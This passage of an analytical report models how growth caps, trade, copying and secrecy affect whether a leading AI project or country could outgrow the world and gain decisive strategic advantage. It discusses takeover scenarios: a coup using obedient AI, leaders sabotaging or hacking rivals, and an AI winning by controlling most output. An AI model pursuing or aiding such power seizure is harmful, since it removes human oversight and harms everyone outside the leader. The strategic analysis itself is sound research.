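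METR's time horizons show a clearer acceleration, at least until early 2026. Anthropic estimates that their doubling time has fallen from seven months to about four. Computing growth alone doesn't readily explain the change, since Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's computing power grew about fourfold a year in 2024 and 2025, doubling every six months. Reasoning models may explain much of the acceleration.

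The latest horizons are hard to interpret because the newest models exceed the range of METR's test. METR could say only that Claude Mythos Preview's horizon was at least 16 hours, and it warned in May 2026 that measurements above that length are unreliable with its present tasks. Its figures therefore can't show whether the next model reaches 20 hours or 200, or whether progress has since accelerated, stayed steady or slowed.

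AI companies can also track how much their own researchers use AI. According to Cunningham and colleagues, OpenAI said in July 2026 that the share of its research computing devoted to internal coding models had grown a hundredfold in six months. That is a doubling about every 27 days. In October, Epoch AI's *Data Insights* found that coding-agent use by OpenAI's researchers, valued at public prices, had recently been doubling roughly every month. But these figures would look the same whether the AI helped the researchers a lot or a little. The share of computing also can't grow another hundredfold if it is already above 1%.

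Two comparisons of the quality of the work suggest that AI is useful in research, but neither measures how much sooner the next model will arrive. Anthropic compared Claude models' choices in AI research with those of human researchers. Mythos Preview's choices were better 64% of the time in April 2026, up from 50% for models released in 2025. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* reports that the people who develop Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, added code that would have taken very high effort on about 8% of working days in the second quarter of 2026, up from 2% a year earlier.

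Other results are less impressive. Ramez Naam, a technology writer, argues in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (2026) that AI performance on OpenAI's real research tasks has been flat. In November, Epoch AI tested Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and four other models on its own staff's work, and none met the standard it expects of an employee (*Our latest work*). A model that fails this demanding test may still save researchers a great deal of time, but these failures make it less likely that AI could already replace them.

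In a forecasting study that METR published in August 2025, the median expert gave a 20% chance that effective compute would grow three times as fast by 2029, and the median superforecaster (someone with an exceptional forecasting record) gave 8%. In May 2026, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark gave a 60% chance that AI would be able to build its own successor without human help by the end of 2028. These forecasts don't necessarily conflict, because a shortage of chips could hold AI back even if it did all the research.

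### Could a steady trend be a growth cap?

A rise of 14 points a year doesn't establish a maximum speed of AI progress, because the index has no natural unit and a straight line on it could represent different kinds of growth. Suppose the score rises from 150 to 164 in one year and to 178 in the next. If each point represents the same proportional gain in ability, ability is growing exponentially. If the score is proportional to ability, the growth rate is falling, from 9.3% in the first year to 8.5% in the second. If later points represent larger proportional gains than earlier ones, the growth rate is rising.

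The steady slope also depends on computing power and research staff, which have roughly tripled every year. The slope might fall if the companies stopped expanding, or rise if AI researchers became much more useful. The change in 2024 shows that a new method can more than double a rate that had looked stable. Two years at the new rate show how fast companies have improved AI with these resources, but we can't infer from them how fast companies could improve it with more chips or better researchers.

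## If every project faces the same maximum rate, what happens to a lead?

Nobody knows the maximum rate at which AI or the economy could grow, but we can work out what any given maximum would do to a lead. In the simplest case, projects don't trade, technology doesn't spread between them, and each project's growth rate depends only on the level it has already reached.

### Leads in time and leads in size

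Two projects that follow the same law of growth pass through each level at the same speed. If one starts six months after the other, it will always be where the leader was six months earlier, so the time lead never changes. In *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* (decisive strategic advantage), the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo compares this to two identical cars accelerating onto a motorway. If one sets off three seconds before the other, it will still be three seconds ahead at full speed, although the distance between them will have grown.

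The ratio between the projects depends on how much the leader has grown during its time lead. A leader that has tripled in the past six months is three times as large as a rival six months behind.

Under exponential growth, that factor stays the same, but under accelerating growth it rises. For the accelerating case, Forethought uses the formula

Y(t) = Y₀/(1 − kY₀t)

where Y is output, Y₀ is output at the start and k is a constant. The growth rate is kY, so an economy twice as large grows twice as fast. Rearranging the formula gives

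1/Y(t) = 1/Y₀ − kt

so 1/Y falls by k each year in every economy, whatever its size. A follower with output F needs (1/F − 1/L)/k years to reach the leader's present output L, and this number stays the same because both fractions fall by equal amounts. But the leader's fraction reaches zero first. Its output is then infinite while the follower's is still finite, so the ratio between them grows without bound.

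The table applies this to the singular growth in the report's first table, where output becomes infinite at year 5. The follower starts six months after the leader, from the same level.

| Years since the leader started | Leader's output relative to follower's, no cap | The same, with a cap of one doubling a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.13 | 1.13 |
| 3 | 1.25 | 1.25 |
| 4 | 1.5 | 1.41 |
| 4.5 | 2 | 1.41 |
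| 4.9 | 6 | 1.41 |
| 4.99 | 51 | 1.41 |

Without a cap, the leader grows to infinity when the follower has grown only tenfold. With the cap, the ratio of leader to follower stops rising soon after year 4, when the follower also reaches the maximum growth rate.

The ratio can also grow without bound when there is no singularity. In the earlier example, where successive yearly rounds multiply capability by 2, 4, 16 and 256, a rival one year behind trails by a factor of 2, then 4, then 16, then 256. So a minimum round length doesn't by itself keep rivals close to the leader.

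If each round adds a fixed amount instead, growth approaches a straight line, as *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* points out. A leader one round ahead might start with 2 units to its rival's 1, but after 99 more rounds it would have only 101 to the rival's 100. Followers therefore do much better under a limit on the absolute gain per year than under a limit on the percentage gain.

### How much is six months worth?

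If no project can grow faster than a rate g, a leader can grow by at most a factor of e^(gτ) in τ years. If a second project follows the same path τ years behind, the ratio between the two can therefore never exceed e^(gτ), and it stays at that value once both grow at the maximum rate.

| Growth rate at the cap | Lead of one month | Lead of six months | Lead of two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% a year | 1.002 | 1.015 | 1.06 |
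| Doubling every year | 1.06 | 1.4 | 4 |
| Doubling every month | 2 | 64 | 17 million |
| Doubling every week | 20 | 67 million | 2 × 10^31 |

A cap on the growth rate protects followers only if the cap multiplied by the leader's time lead is small. If output doubles once a year, two projects that are each six months behind together produce more than the leader. If output doubles once a month, it takes 64 such projects to match the leader.

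The largest ratios in the table are impossible on Earth. If sunlight limits the energy supply to about 3,000 times today's, an economy that doubles every week reaches that limit in less than three months. A leader six months ahead would reach it before its rival began to grow.

Real projects also improve in jumps. Suppose each project quadruples its capability in a single jump every six months, and the follower is three months behind. The leader is then four times as capable for three months, level with the follower for the next three, and the cycle repeats. The formula gives a ratio of 2, which is the geometric average, but the follower has to survive the months when the ratio is 4.

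It is much harder to say what ratio would be decisive. In *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, Kokotajlo (2019) argues that a country thirty years ahead of everyone else could have conquered the world at several points in the past three centuries. Iron-hulled steamships, for instance, made the best fleets of 1850 obsolete by 1860. He also thinks the Germany of 1939 would probably have beaten the whole world of 1910. He reasons that if progress becomes 10 to 100 times as fast, a lead of 3 to 0.3 years should be enough.

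On this argument, the size of an advantage is in effect the growth rate multiplied by the time lead. At 3% a year, an economy grows about 2.4-fold in thirty years. The same growth takes 18 months at 0.59 a year, Binder's estimate for automated industry in emergency use, and 39 days at one doubling a month. Kokotajlo equates a six-month lead with 15 to 150 years of progress during the Industrial Revolution, but his own speed-up implies 5 to 50 years.

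Output is only a rough guide to military power, though. According to Kokotajlo, a single warship of a new type could defeat every older ship combined, so building more of the old ships wouldn't have helped. A 2.4 to 1 advantage in output might not be decisive between countries with similar weapons, but a country with a new kind of weapon might need only a much smaller one.

### A project in a world that stays slow

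Most of the world economy may not be on the same path as the leading projects. Suppose a project produces a share s of world output and grows at the cap g, while everyone else continues to grow at about 3% a year. It draws level with the rest of the world combined after

ln((1 − s)/s) / (g − 0.03)

years. The table uses Binder's rates for automated industry in emergency and round-the-clock use, and adds a much faster case.

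| Starting share of world output | Cap of 0.59 per year | Cap of 0.95 per year | Doubling every month |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 12.3 years | 7.5 years | 10 months |
| 1% | 8.2 years | 5.0 years | 6.7 months |
| 10% | 3.9 years | 2.4 years | 3.2 months |
| 25% | 2.0 years | 1.2 years | 1.6 months |

A project producing a thousandth of world output, about $125 billion a year, would overtake the rest of the world under any of these caps if it could keep growing at the maximum rate while everyone else stayed slow. A lower cap would delay this, giving the others more time to respond. At a cap of 0.59 per year, a starting share a hundred times as large would shorten the wait only from about twelve years to four.

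Forethought considers a similar race in which one company has a monopoly on the most advanced AI, $1 trillion of factories, robots and other physical capital, and nine months before a rival catches up. If its capital doubles every month, it will have $512 trillion by then, compared with about $400 trillion in the rest of the world. Forethought thinks growth this fast is unlikely when AI first reaches human level, and estimates that capital would then take about a year to double. At that rate, the company would have only $1.7 trillion after nine months. Forethought finds monthly doubling more plausible if the company's AI has already been through a software intelligence explosion.

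The company also has to acquire its first trillion dollars of capital before the nine months begin, which Forethought calls a generous assumption. If it started with $10 billion, it would need another seven months of monthly doublings to reach a trillion. Under a growth cap, the company can't make up for a small start by growing faster later.

### A world that starts later

The rest of the world probably won't stay slow if one project shows that much faster growth is possible. Suppose that everyone else reaches the same cap after a delay of D years. During the delay, the project's output relative to everyone else's rises by a factor of

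e^((g − 0.03)D)

and after that it stays fixed, because both grow at the same rate.

| Cap | Delay of 6 months | 1 year | 2 years | 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.59 per year | 1.3 | 1.8 | 3.1 | 16 |
| 0.95 per year | 1.6 | 2.5 | 6.3 | 99 |
| Doubling every month | 63 | 4,000 | 16 million | 10^18 |

At the slowest of these rates, a project that starts with a thousandth of world output and has a five-year head start ends up with only 1.6%. With monthly doublings, a one-year head start would give the same project 80%.

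A large country needs much less time. According to Forethought, the United States produces about a quarter of world output. At 0.59 a year, it would reach half after a two-year head start. Forethought also says Britain's share of world output rose eightfold during the Industrial Revolution, and calculates that a similar change would take the United States to about 70%. An eightfold rise relative to everyone else takes about 3.7 years at that same rate of 0.59.

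The rest of the world might also speed up gradually. If its growth rate rises steadily from 0.03 to the cap over four years, the leader gains as much as it would if the rest of the world stayed at 0.03 for two years and then jumped to the cap. The leader's gain depends on the difference in growth rates added up over the whole period, so early progress helps followers even when they are still far below the cap.

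Small early differences can become large before the cap takes effect. For example, two isolated economies might both follow Forethought's formula for accelerating growth, with one 10% larger than the other. If the smaller one grows at 3% a year, the larger grows at 3.3%, and the smaller is about three years behind. With a cap of 0.59, the larger economy is six times as large by the time both have reached the cap, and it stays six times as large. Without the acceleration, it would have stayed 10% larger.

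Real countries are unlikely to diverge this much for that reason alone, because small countries that trade and borrow technology don't grow more slowly just because they are small. But the example shows why early share matters so much under a cap, because once everyone reaches the same maximum rate, a follower can't catch up by growing faster.

### A world already at the cap

If the whole economy is already growing at its maximum rate, nobody can gain share by growing faster. But an economy has to reinvest all its output to grow at this maximum, called its von Neumann rate. A country whose people consume some of its output will therefore grow more slowly, and will lose share to countries that consume less of theirs.

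Suppose two countries start out the same size and have the same technology and the same maximum growth rate, 0.80 a year, throughout. One reinvests everything and grows at the maximum rate, while the other reinvests half and therefore grows at about 0.40. After two years the first country is a little more than twice as large as the second, and after ten years it is 55 times as large.

Even a small project could overtake the rest of the world by reinvesting a larger share of its output. If a project with 1% of world output reinvests everything, it catches up with the rest of the world in about 11 years if everyone else reinvests half, 23 years if they reinvest 75%, and 57 years if they reinvest 90%.

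The country that reinvests half might have little reason to save more for its own benefit, because its output and consumption still double about every 21 months, which would be extraordinary by present standards. It would give up more consumption only if it cared about its relative position. A government that can hold down its people's spending would therefore have an advantage over one that can't.

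A project can also gain by trading on favourable terms, buying assets for less than they are worth, seizing resources or taking political control of others. Buying capital at its full price doesn't make a project wealthier, because it gives up something of equal value. But the project might gain power by exchanging ordinary assets for chip factories or power stations.

Ownership therefore matters more when growth rates are equal. Someone who owns 5% of the world's capital and reinvests all the returns keeps at least 5%, whoever runs the factories. Equal growth rates across projects wouldn't protect a worker who owns no capital and loses their wages to automation, and they would preserve whatever inequality existed when growth reached the cap.

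### Followers can catch up at a ceiling

A ceiling on the level of capability helps the followers. Suppose capability can rise a thousandfold, or about ten doublings, and each project's capability doubles every month. A leader with a six-month head start reaches the ceiling after ten months, when it is still 64 times as capable as its rival. Three months later it is only eight times as capable, and after sixteen months the two are equally capable.

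With weekly doublings, the leader reaches the ceiling after ten weeks, before its rival has started. The ratio between them is then a thousand instead of 67 million, which is still very large, and it stays there for 16 weeks. The rival then starts and catches up in ten weeks. So the ceiling makes the advantage temporary, but the leader may have had months to use it.

The follower might not catch up completely. Ord suggests that an intelligence explosion could stall because of a limitation in the AI that started it, so two projects might not level off at the same capability. A follower with a better design could end up ahead.

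A leader could also use the time before others catch up to take unowned resources. In Forethought's example, a country has 90% of world output when its technology reaches its limits. Other countries would eventually catch up, but if the leader has already claimed 90% of the solar system's resources, which is no more than its share of current output, most of its advantage becomes permanent.

### Software may have a much higher cap

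The calculations so far give each project a single growth rate, but AI software could improve much faster than industrial output could grow. Suppose software can become twice as good every month until it has improved a thousandfold, while industrial output can double only once a year. A project with a six-month lead in both would have software 64 times as good as its rival's, but only 1.4 times the industrial output.

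The software would reach its ceiling after ten months, by which time the leader's industry would have grown only 1.8-fold. The leader could then run 64 times as many AI workers on the same chips, and it might use them to break into the follower's computers or design better weapons. A low cap on industrial growth does not protect against attacks that need little industry, so a follower that looked only at factories might underestimate its danger.

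The leader could also use its better AI to raise its industrial cap. If better production methods let it grow at 0.95 a year while its rival grows at 0.59, its industry gains only 20% relative to the rival's in six months, but grows sixfold relative to it in five years. A short software lead therefore changes industrial shares little unless the leader finds far faster methods than its rival's, or keeps the rival from learning them for years.

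Assuming that projects learn nothing from one another pushes the results in the opposite direction. Kokotajlo's original model lets each project use all public discoveries as well as its own secret ones, and he concluded that the leader would get further and further ahead. He later recommended against including the post in a review of the year's best work, because he had confused two measures of a lead, the number of secret ideas the leader has and the time its rival would need to catch up.

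If everyone in the field has access to about 100 new ideas a year, a project with 100 secret ideas is about a year ahead. If progress speeds up to 1,000 ideas a year and most are public, the same secrets put the project only about five weeks ahead. The *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* compares public progress to a strong wind that pushes both the leader's car and its rival's. When 90% of the leader's new ideas come from public sources, its lead in ideas grows slightly, but its lead in time becomes much shorter. Keeping a three-year lead through such a period would be almost as hard as turning a three-year lead into a thirty-year lead during the twentieth century.

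A lead can get shorter in time without getting weaker, since more can happen in each week. One commenter asked whether military advantage should depend on the lead in ideas rather than time, and Kokotajlo agreed that there was probably a better model along those lines. Suppose every project's capability doubles once a year and the leader is six months ahead, which makes it 1.4 times as capable as its rival. If shared discoveries then speed both up to one doubling a month, the leader is still 1.4 times as capable, but its time lead shrinks to about two weeks. If each project sped up only through its own work, the lead would stay at six months and the ratio would rise to 64.

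## Could one project or country still outgrow everyone else?

Real countries and companies buy from and copy one another, so a leader and its rivals depend partly on each other for growth. In an August 2025 article for Forethought, Tom Davidson examines how this affects a country that leads in AI. He starts with accelerating growth, in which the larger economy grows faster, and considers whether trade, dependence on foreign suppliers, copying or fear of setting a precedent would stop the leader from pulling away. He leaves aside whether other countries would use force.

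### Why half of world output matters

Countries that trade freely can draw on their combined output. If the United States, which produces a quarter of world output, stopped trading just as growth began to accelerate everywhere, the other countries could form a bloc with the remaining three quarters and outgrow it. Davidson concludes that a leader needs more than half of world output to outgrow the rest. He thinks America or China could reach that share through a lead in AI, and that America and its allies together are already slightly above half.

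A leader with more than half of world output also has more bargaining power, because it can threaten to stop trading and still outgrow everyone else. A country with a quarter can't make that threat, since its share would shrink without trade.

Having more than half of world output matters less if growth has a cap. Suppose one bloc has 51% and the other has 49%, the smaller one grows at 3% a year, and each bloc's growth rate rises in proportion to its output. The larger bloc is then about 16 months ahead. Without a cap, it would eventually produce nearly everything. With a cap of 0.59 per year, Binder's estimate for automated industry in emergency use, the larger bloc's share would settle at about 68%. With a cap of one doubling a month, it would still end up with more than 99.9%.

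### The cost of going it alone

No country makes everything it needs. Chips are the hardest thing for one country to make alone, because companies in many countries each do a step that the others can't. If America cut itself off, it would have to rediscover what the Dutch company ASML knows about lithography machines before it could make more of the best chips.

Forethought considers a sudden break that cuts every country's output to a third. A leader that had more than half of world output would still have more than half. It could also withdraw gradually, so that its output grew more slowly for a while but never fell. Davidson thinks a government might accept this, because a few weeks of slow growth would be a small sacrifice for lasting economic dominance.

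The time needed to recover from a loss depends on how fast the economy can grow. A threefold loss takes 11 days to make up if output doubles every week, but nearly two years at a growth rate of 0.59 per year. The two sides may also lose different amounts. A leader in AI software that imports its chip equipment might lose more than the countries that sell it the equipment, and its share of output could fall below half as a result.

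### Selling AI makes the customers grow

Davidson finds copying the most convincing objection. The leader has to discover each technology, while a follower can start from the finished product. When OpenAI announced o1, its first reasoning model, it published a graph showing that the model did better with more computing power to think with. According to Forethought, the announcement alone made it much easier to build similar systems. Customers can also train their own models on a model's answers, and anyone who buys a robot can take it apart.

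Customers also gain without copying anything. AI supplies thinking, which is worth most when combined with workers, machines and raw materials, most of which are outside the United States. In Davidson's example, an American AI tells German workers how to build robots with the machines they already have, and the robots then build more robots. If only one company sells such AI, it can charge a monopoly price and keep most of the gain, but if several compete, the German firms may keep most of it. In both cases the new factories are in Germany, where the government can tax them.

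The leader could refuse to sell its AI. Suppose it has 30% of world output, and the whole world would grow at 0.59 per year if it sold to everyone. If it refuses, it grows at 0.45 and everyone else grows at 0.20. After five years, the leader's share of world output has doubled to 60%, but it produces only half as much as it would have by selling.

A company has little reason to make this sacrifice. It would lose the revenue, perhaps to a Chinese competitor, while the whole country would share the benefit of keeping foreigners behind. The government would therefore have to forbid sales that make its own citizens richer, or charge foreign buyers enough to compensate for what they learn. Davidson doubts that America is coordinated enough to do this. Many Americans would also object to making other democracies, and themselves, poorer to gain a larger share.

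### Who would make the effort?

Davidson tentatively concludes that the leading country could probably outgrow the rest of the world, but only with a concerted effort to stop its technology from spreading. He thinks the most likely case is a coalition of America and its allies that extends today's export controls on AI chips to outgrow authoritarian countries. A coalition led by China could outgrow its rivals in the same way. He also considers a coup in which a small group uses obedient AI to run the government and much of the economy, which would let it block any trade that helped foreigners catch up.

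A coalition might hesitate to outgrow everyone else because some of its members could later be left behind in the same way. Forethought imagines 100 people with equal shares of the economy. If 51 of them break away and outgrow the other 49, then 26 of the 51 can do the same to the remaining 25, and so on. People who foresee this might prefer that nobody breaks away in the first place. Davidson thinks that a shared ideology could hold a coalition together, and that a country's government could stop part of its economy from breaking away.

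That assumes the government remains stronger than the people who own the AI. If a few companies come to produce most of a country's output, they may no longer need its taxpayers or its workers, and the government would have less to threaten them with.

### What a secretive project still has to buy

An older model by Ben Hoffman, *Modeling intelligence as a project-specific factor of production*, covers the same choice for a single AI project. The project's AI can work on its own software or work for customers and spend the income on hardware. Let S be the quality of its software, H the amount of hardware, I the intelligence of the AI, and A the share of its work that goes into its own software. Then

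dS/dt = bIA

dH/dt = cI(1−A)

where b is how much a unit of work improves the software and c is how much hardware a unit of work can pay for. Intelligence rises with S^αH^β, where α and β measure how much software and hardware matter. The project becomes intelligent fastest if it sets

A = α/(α+β)

At this value, a little more work on software raises intelligence by as much as a little more work for customers. If software and hardware matter equally, the AI should spend half its time working for customers, however expensive hardware is. If software matters three times as much as hardware, the AI should spend only a quarter of its time working for customers.

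Hoffman argues that a single winner is unlikely if projects license their algorithms to one another, because anyone can then assemble an up-to-date AI whenever it is profitable. Hoffman also argues that the leader could get well ahead if projects keep their algorithms secret, especially if it spends most of its effort on software that nobody else can use. Neither conclusion comes from the equations, which model only one project and so can't be used to estimate how far behind the others would fall.

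In this model, a secretive project still depends on the rest of the economy for hardware. If α and β are both a half and I equals S^αH^β, intelligence settles into exponential growth at a rate of ½√(bc). With b and c both equal to 2, that is 1.0 per year. If an embargo makes hardware ten times as expensive, the rate falls to 0.32. If the project can't get any more hardware, its software keeps improving but its growth rate falls towards zero. A project can therefore keep its algorithms secret and still grow quickly, as long as it can buy chips.

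Investors can take the place of customers for a time. If they pay for enough hardware, the AI can work entirely on improving its own software. A company with patient investors could therefore keep growing while selling very little, until the investors wanted their money back or the company needed more than they could provide.

Hoffman's model also assumes that a project can sell its AI's work without revealing anything about its software. If customers can train their own models on the AI's answers, each sale reduces the project's lead.

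### Would automation stop the leaks?

Kokotajlo thinks Davidson overestimates how quickly technology would spread. In his *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*, he had already suggested that no country dominated the world during the Industrial Revolution because spies had an entire economy to steal from and decades to do it. An AI company could keep its secrets inside one organisation, and might need to keep them for only a few months.

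He developed the argument in reply to Davidson. If a country's technology advances at a hundred times the normal pace, foreign engineers who take a year to understand a product will have copied something the equivalent of a century out of date. Spies would also learn less, because once AI does the research, few or no humans will know the important details, and a foreign agent can't join a research team made up of AIs. The leader's AI should also be better at keeping hackers out.

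Davidson answered that AI should speed up copying at least as much as inventing, because the copier has extra clues to work from. He was assuming, though, that the followers would have powerful AI too, perhaps because the leader's own companies had sold it to them, while Kokotajlo was imagining followers whose AI was months behind and much weaker. Kokotajlo agreed that copying would speed up if both sides had equally good AI.

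Davidson accepts that a six-month lead could be too much to make up. He estimates that it might mean a millionfold difference in effective compute in a very fast software explosion. That could be like having a thousand times as many researchers, who also think four times as fast and are much cleverer. But he expects most technology to spread through sales and publications rather than spying. He also points out that a software explosion has to end at some point. Followers would then get AI about as good as the leader's, and might still have years of industrial growth in which to catch up.

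Kokotajlo doesn't expect rivals to have years to catch up. He thinks the industrial explosion would begin before the software explosion ended, and that a leader who saw a rival six months behind would use that time to sabotage it. Much of this disagreement is about how fast software and industry can grow. If software can't double more than once a month, a six-month lead gives at most a 64-fold advantage in software, rather than a millionfold one. If factories can't double in less than a year, the leader's industry barely grows before the rival's AI catches up.

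They also disagree about suppliers. Davidson thinks ASML could demand a large share of the profits from any chip machines it developed with the leader's AI, because if the leader refused, ASML could wait six months and make a deal with the second-best project. Kokotajlo replies that the leader could buy ASML, bribe its staff, hack its computers or go directly to its suppliers. According to Davidson, much of what ASML knows is in its employees' heads or on offline computers, and it built its factories with many years' worth of output from its suppliers, so replicating the factories would take months even for a far more efficient project. ASML's position is strong if the leader is only a few months ahead, but much weaker if the leader can keep everyone else from developing comparable AI for years.

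### Could a single company do it?

Davidson gives the example of a company whose $1 trillion of physical capital doubles every month for nine months, and so passes the rest of the world's $400 trillion. The example starts after the company has won a monopoly on the best AI. Forethought suggests the company could get there by being the first to automate AI research, then using its better algorithms to attract investors and buy most of the world's AI chips. It could also sabotage its rivals or lobby for rules that hold them back. It would then have to build factories and robots very quickly without the government stopping it, although the government would have obvious reasons to. A company does have one advantage over a country, because it can more easily turn down profitable sales that would help others catch up.

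Davidson later decided to start counting from the end of the software explosion, because a rival that caught up after that would have equally good AI. By the end of the explosion, the company would have much better AI for designing robots and would have had longer to experiment with them.

Davidson would still bet against one company outgrowing everyone else, but he now thinks the most plausible scenarios involve a lead of about six months, $250 billion of physical capital and robots that double every month at first, then faster. Six doublings at a constant monthly pace would turn $250 billion into only $16 trillion. To reach $400 trillion in six months, the company would need each doubling to take about 13% less time than the one before.

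A growth cap could decide the outcome. Suppose the company starts with $1 trillion of capital, growing at a rate that would double it in 2.4 months, and the doubling time then halves with every three doublings, as Davidson and Hadshar suggest for the economy as a whole. The company reaches $400 trillion after nine months, just as its rival catches up, and its capital is by then doubling every ten days. If capital could never double faster than once a month, the company would need about eleven months to reach $400 trillion, and its rival would catch up first.

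### Can a temporary lead become permanent in space?

Less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches the Earth, so a leader that claimed the solar system's resources could keep its advantage after others caught up. Forethought leaves open whether the leader could take more than its share. A country with 60% of world output might claim only 60% of the solar system, because the others would see what was at stake and resist. But it might get over 90% if whoever arrives first has a large advantage, or if it could convince other countries that it would never threaten them at home.

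If claiming a resource means putting equipment there, how much the leader could take before others arrived depends on how fast it can build. With a two-year lead, it could expand its space industry only 3.3-fold at a growth rate of 0.59, compared with 17-millionfold at one doubling a month. If planting a flag is enough, the growth rate hardly matters, but the leader would need other countries to respect its claim after they had caught up.

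### How large are the gaps today?

GPT-4 stayed at the top of Epoch AI's capability index for about a year after its release in March 2023. Epoch AI reports that no model since has led for much more than three months. According to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*, a new model has taken the lead 17 times since February 2024, and the median model has held it for about seven weeks. At its recent pace of 14 points a year, the index rises about two points in seven weeks. But a company can lead for longer than any one of its models if it replaces its own best model with a better one.

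The lag of open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, shows roughly how long the rest of the world has to wait for a new capability. In October 2025, Epoch AI estimated that these models were about three months behind the best closed models. In May 2026, it put the average gap since January at four months, or eight points on the index. At its average pace, the index takes about seven months to rise eight points, so the four-month difference in release dates may understate the gap.

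Open-weight models are further behind in computer security. AISI, the British government's AI testing institute, found that GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, was four to seven months behind the frontier, compared with six to ten months for earlier open-weight models. CAISI, AISI's American counterpart, judged GLM-5.2 significantly less capable in this field than the strongest closed American models. In October 2026, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put its successor, GLM-5.3, six to seven months behind. AISI and Epoch AI use different tests, so we can't conclude from the two figures that the gap has grown again.

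According to Epoch AI, every model at the frontier since 2023 has come from the United States, and Chinese models have been seven months behind on average.

| What the figure compares | Gap | Period or date | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| One leading model and the next | 7 weeks (median) | since February 2024 | The Decoder |
| Open-weight and closed models, overall | 3 months | October 2025 | Epoch AI |
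| Open-weight and closed models, overall | 4 months | January to May 2026 | Epoch AI |
| Open-weight and closed models, computer security | 4 to 7 months | July 2026 | AISI |
| Open-weight and closed models, computer security | 6 to 7 months | October 2026 | Epoch AI |
| Chinese and American models, overall | 7 months (range 4 to 14) | since 2023 | Epoch AI |

These gaps are small mainly because progress is still fairly slow. If effective compute grows fifteenfold a year, a project with a seven-month lead has about five times as much as its follower. If progress became ten times as fast and the follower stayed seven months behind, the leader would have about seven million times as much, unless software reached its limits first. Followers would have to copy much faster than they do now to keep the ratio at five.

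Access to chips may become more important too. American export controls restrict which AI chips Chinese companies can buy, but a follower can apparently match an older model with far less computing power. The Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K2.5 in January 2026, less than six months after GPT-5. Kimi K2.5 scored 148 on the index and GPT-5 scored 150, a difference well within the margin of error. By Epoch AI's estimates, training Kimi K2.5 took about an eleventh as much compute as training GPT-5, although the figure for GPT-5 is speculative.

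The controls would hurt more if AI did the research, because a project with fewer chips could run fewer AI researchers and experiments. In the standard research equation with λ at 0.6, a project with ten times as many chips progresses about four times as fast at the same level of software. A follower can copy finished discoveries with few chips, but it needs many to overtake the leader.

Public comparisons also miss models that developers keep private. The same Epoch AI data list Google DeepMind's AI co-mathematician as unreleased and give no index score for it. Suppose the leader uses each new model internally for four months before releasing it, while its followers release theirs immediately. A measured gap of four months would be a real gap of eight. The delay would matter most for models that are good at AI research, which the leader has the strongest reason to keep private.

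### Is economic size the right measure of power?

Outgrowing a country doesn't give anyone control over it so long as it can retaliate with nuclear weapons after any attack. Sam Winter-Levy, who studies technology and security at the Carnegie Endowment, raised this objection with Davidson. The American economy is about 15 times the size of Russia's and 1,000 times North Korea's, but America can't dictate to either because both have nuclear weapons.

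AI might make it possible to find and destroy those weapons first. In an interview with Luisa Rodriguez, Winter-Levy and his co-author Nikita Lalwani argue that an attacker would need to be almost certain of success, and couldn't test a real first strike in advance. Even a 95% effective strike would be an enormous gamble, because a target with 300 warheads would still have 15 left. They find a cyberattack on the networks that connect leaders to their weapons more plausible than an attack on bunkers 700 metres underground.

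Davidson accepts that his article should have discussed deterrence. He replies that a country with most of the world's output would also have far better technology, which would probably let it disable other countries' weapons eventually. That may be right in the long run, but the decisive advantage would then be the technology, and economic growth is only one way to get it.

A technological lead can also matter long before it affects economic output. According to Epoch AI, GLM-5.3 turned security fixes for Firefox into working attacks before users had received the updates. It did this for six releases, for roughly $1,000 each. GLM-5.3 was months behind the frontier, and its abilities would not show up in any economic statistic.

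One commenter on the *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* suggests using economic size to set an upper bound on the advantage an AI would need, because an AI that controlled more than half of world output could probably win by brute force. Nobody has a good lower bound, because it depends on how well untested methods of persuasion, hacking or warfare would work. Another commenter distinguishes a broad advantage across many fields from an overwhelming one in a single important field. Output is a reasonable guide to the first but can miss the second completely.

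Output statistics also record production by location, regardless of who controls it. If American AI ran most German factories, the factories' output would still count as German. European powers once built mines, railways and plantations in their colonies and held most of the power there, even though much of the output was produced locally.

A company might also be able to control its own country without outgrowing it. Kokotajlo thinks it could get the American government to do what it wanted by using AI to lobby, organise political campaigns and break a few laws, rather than by fighting. The company would then control about a quarter of world output without having to build that capacity itself.
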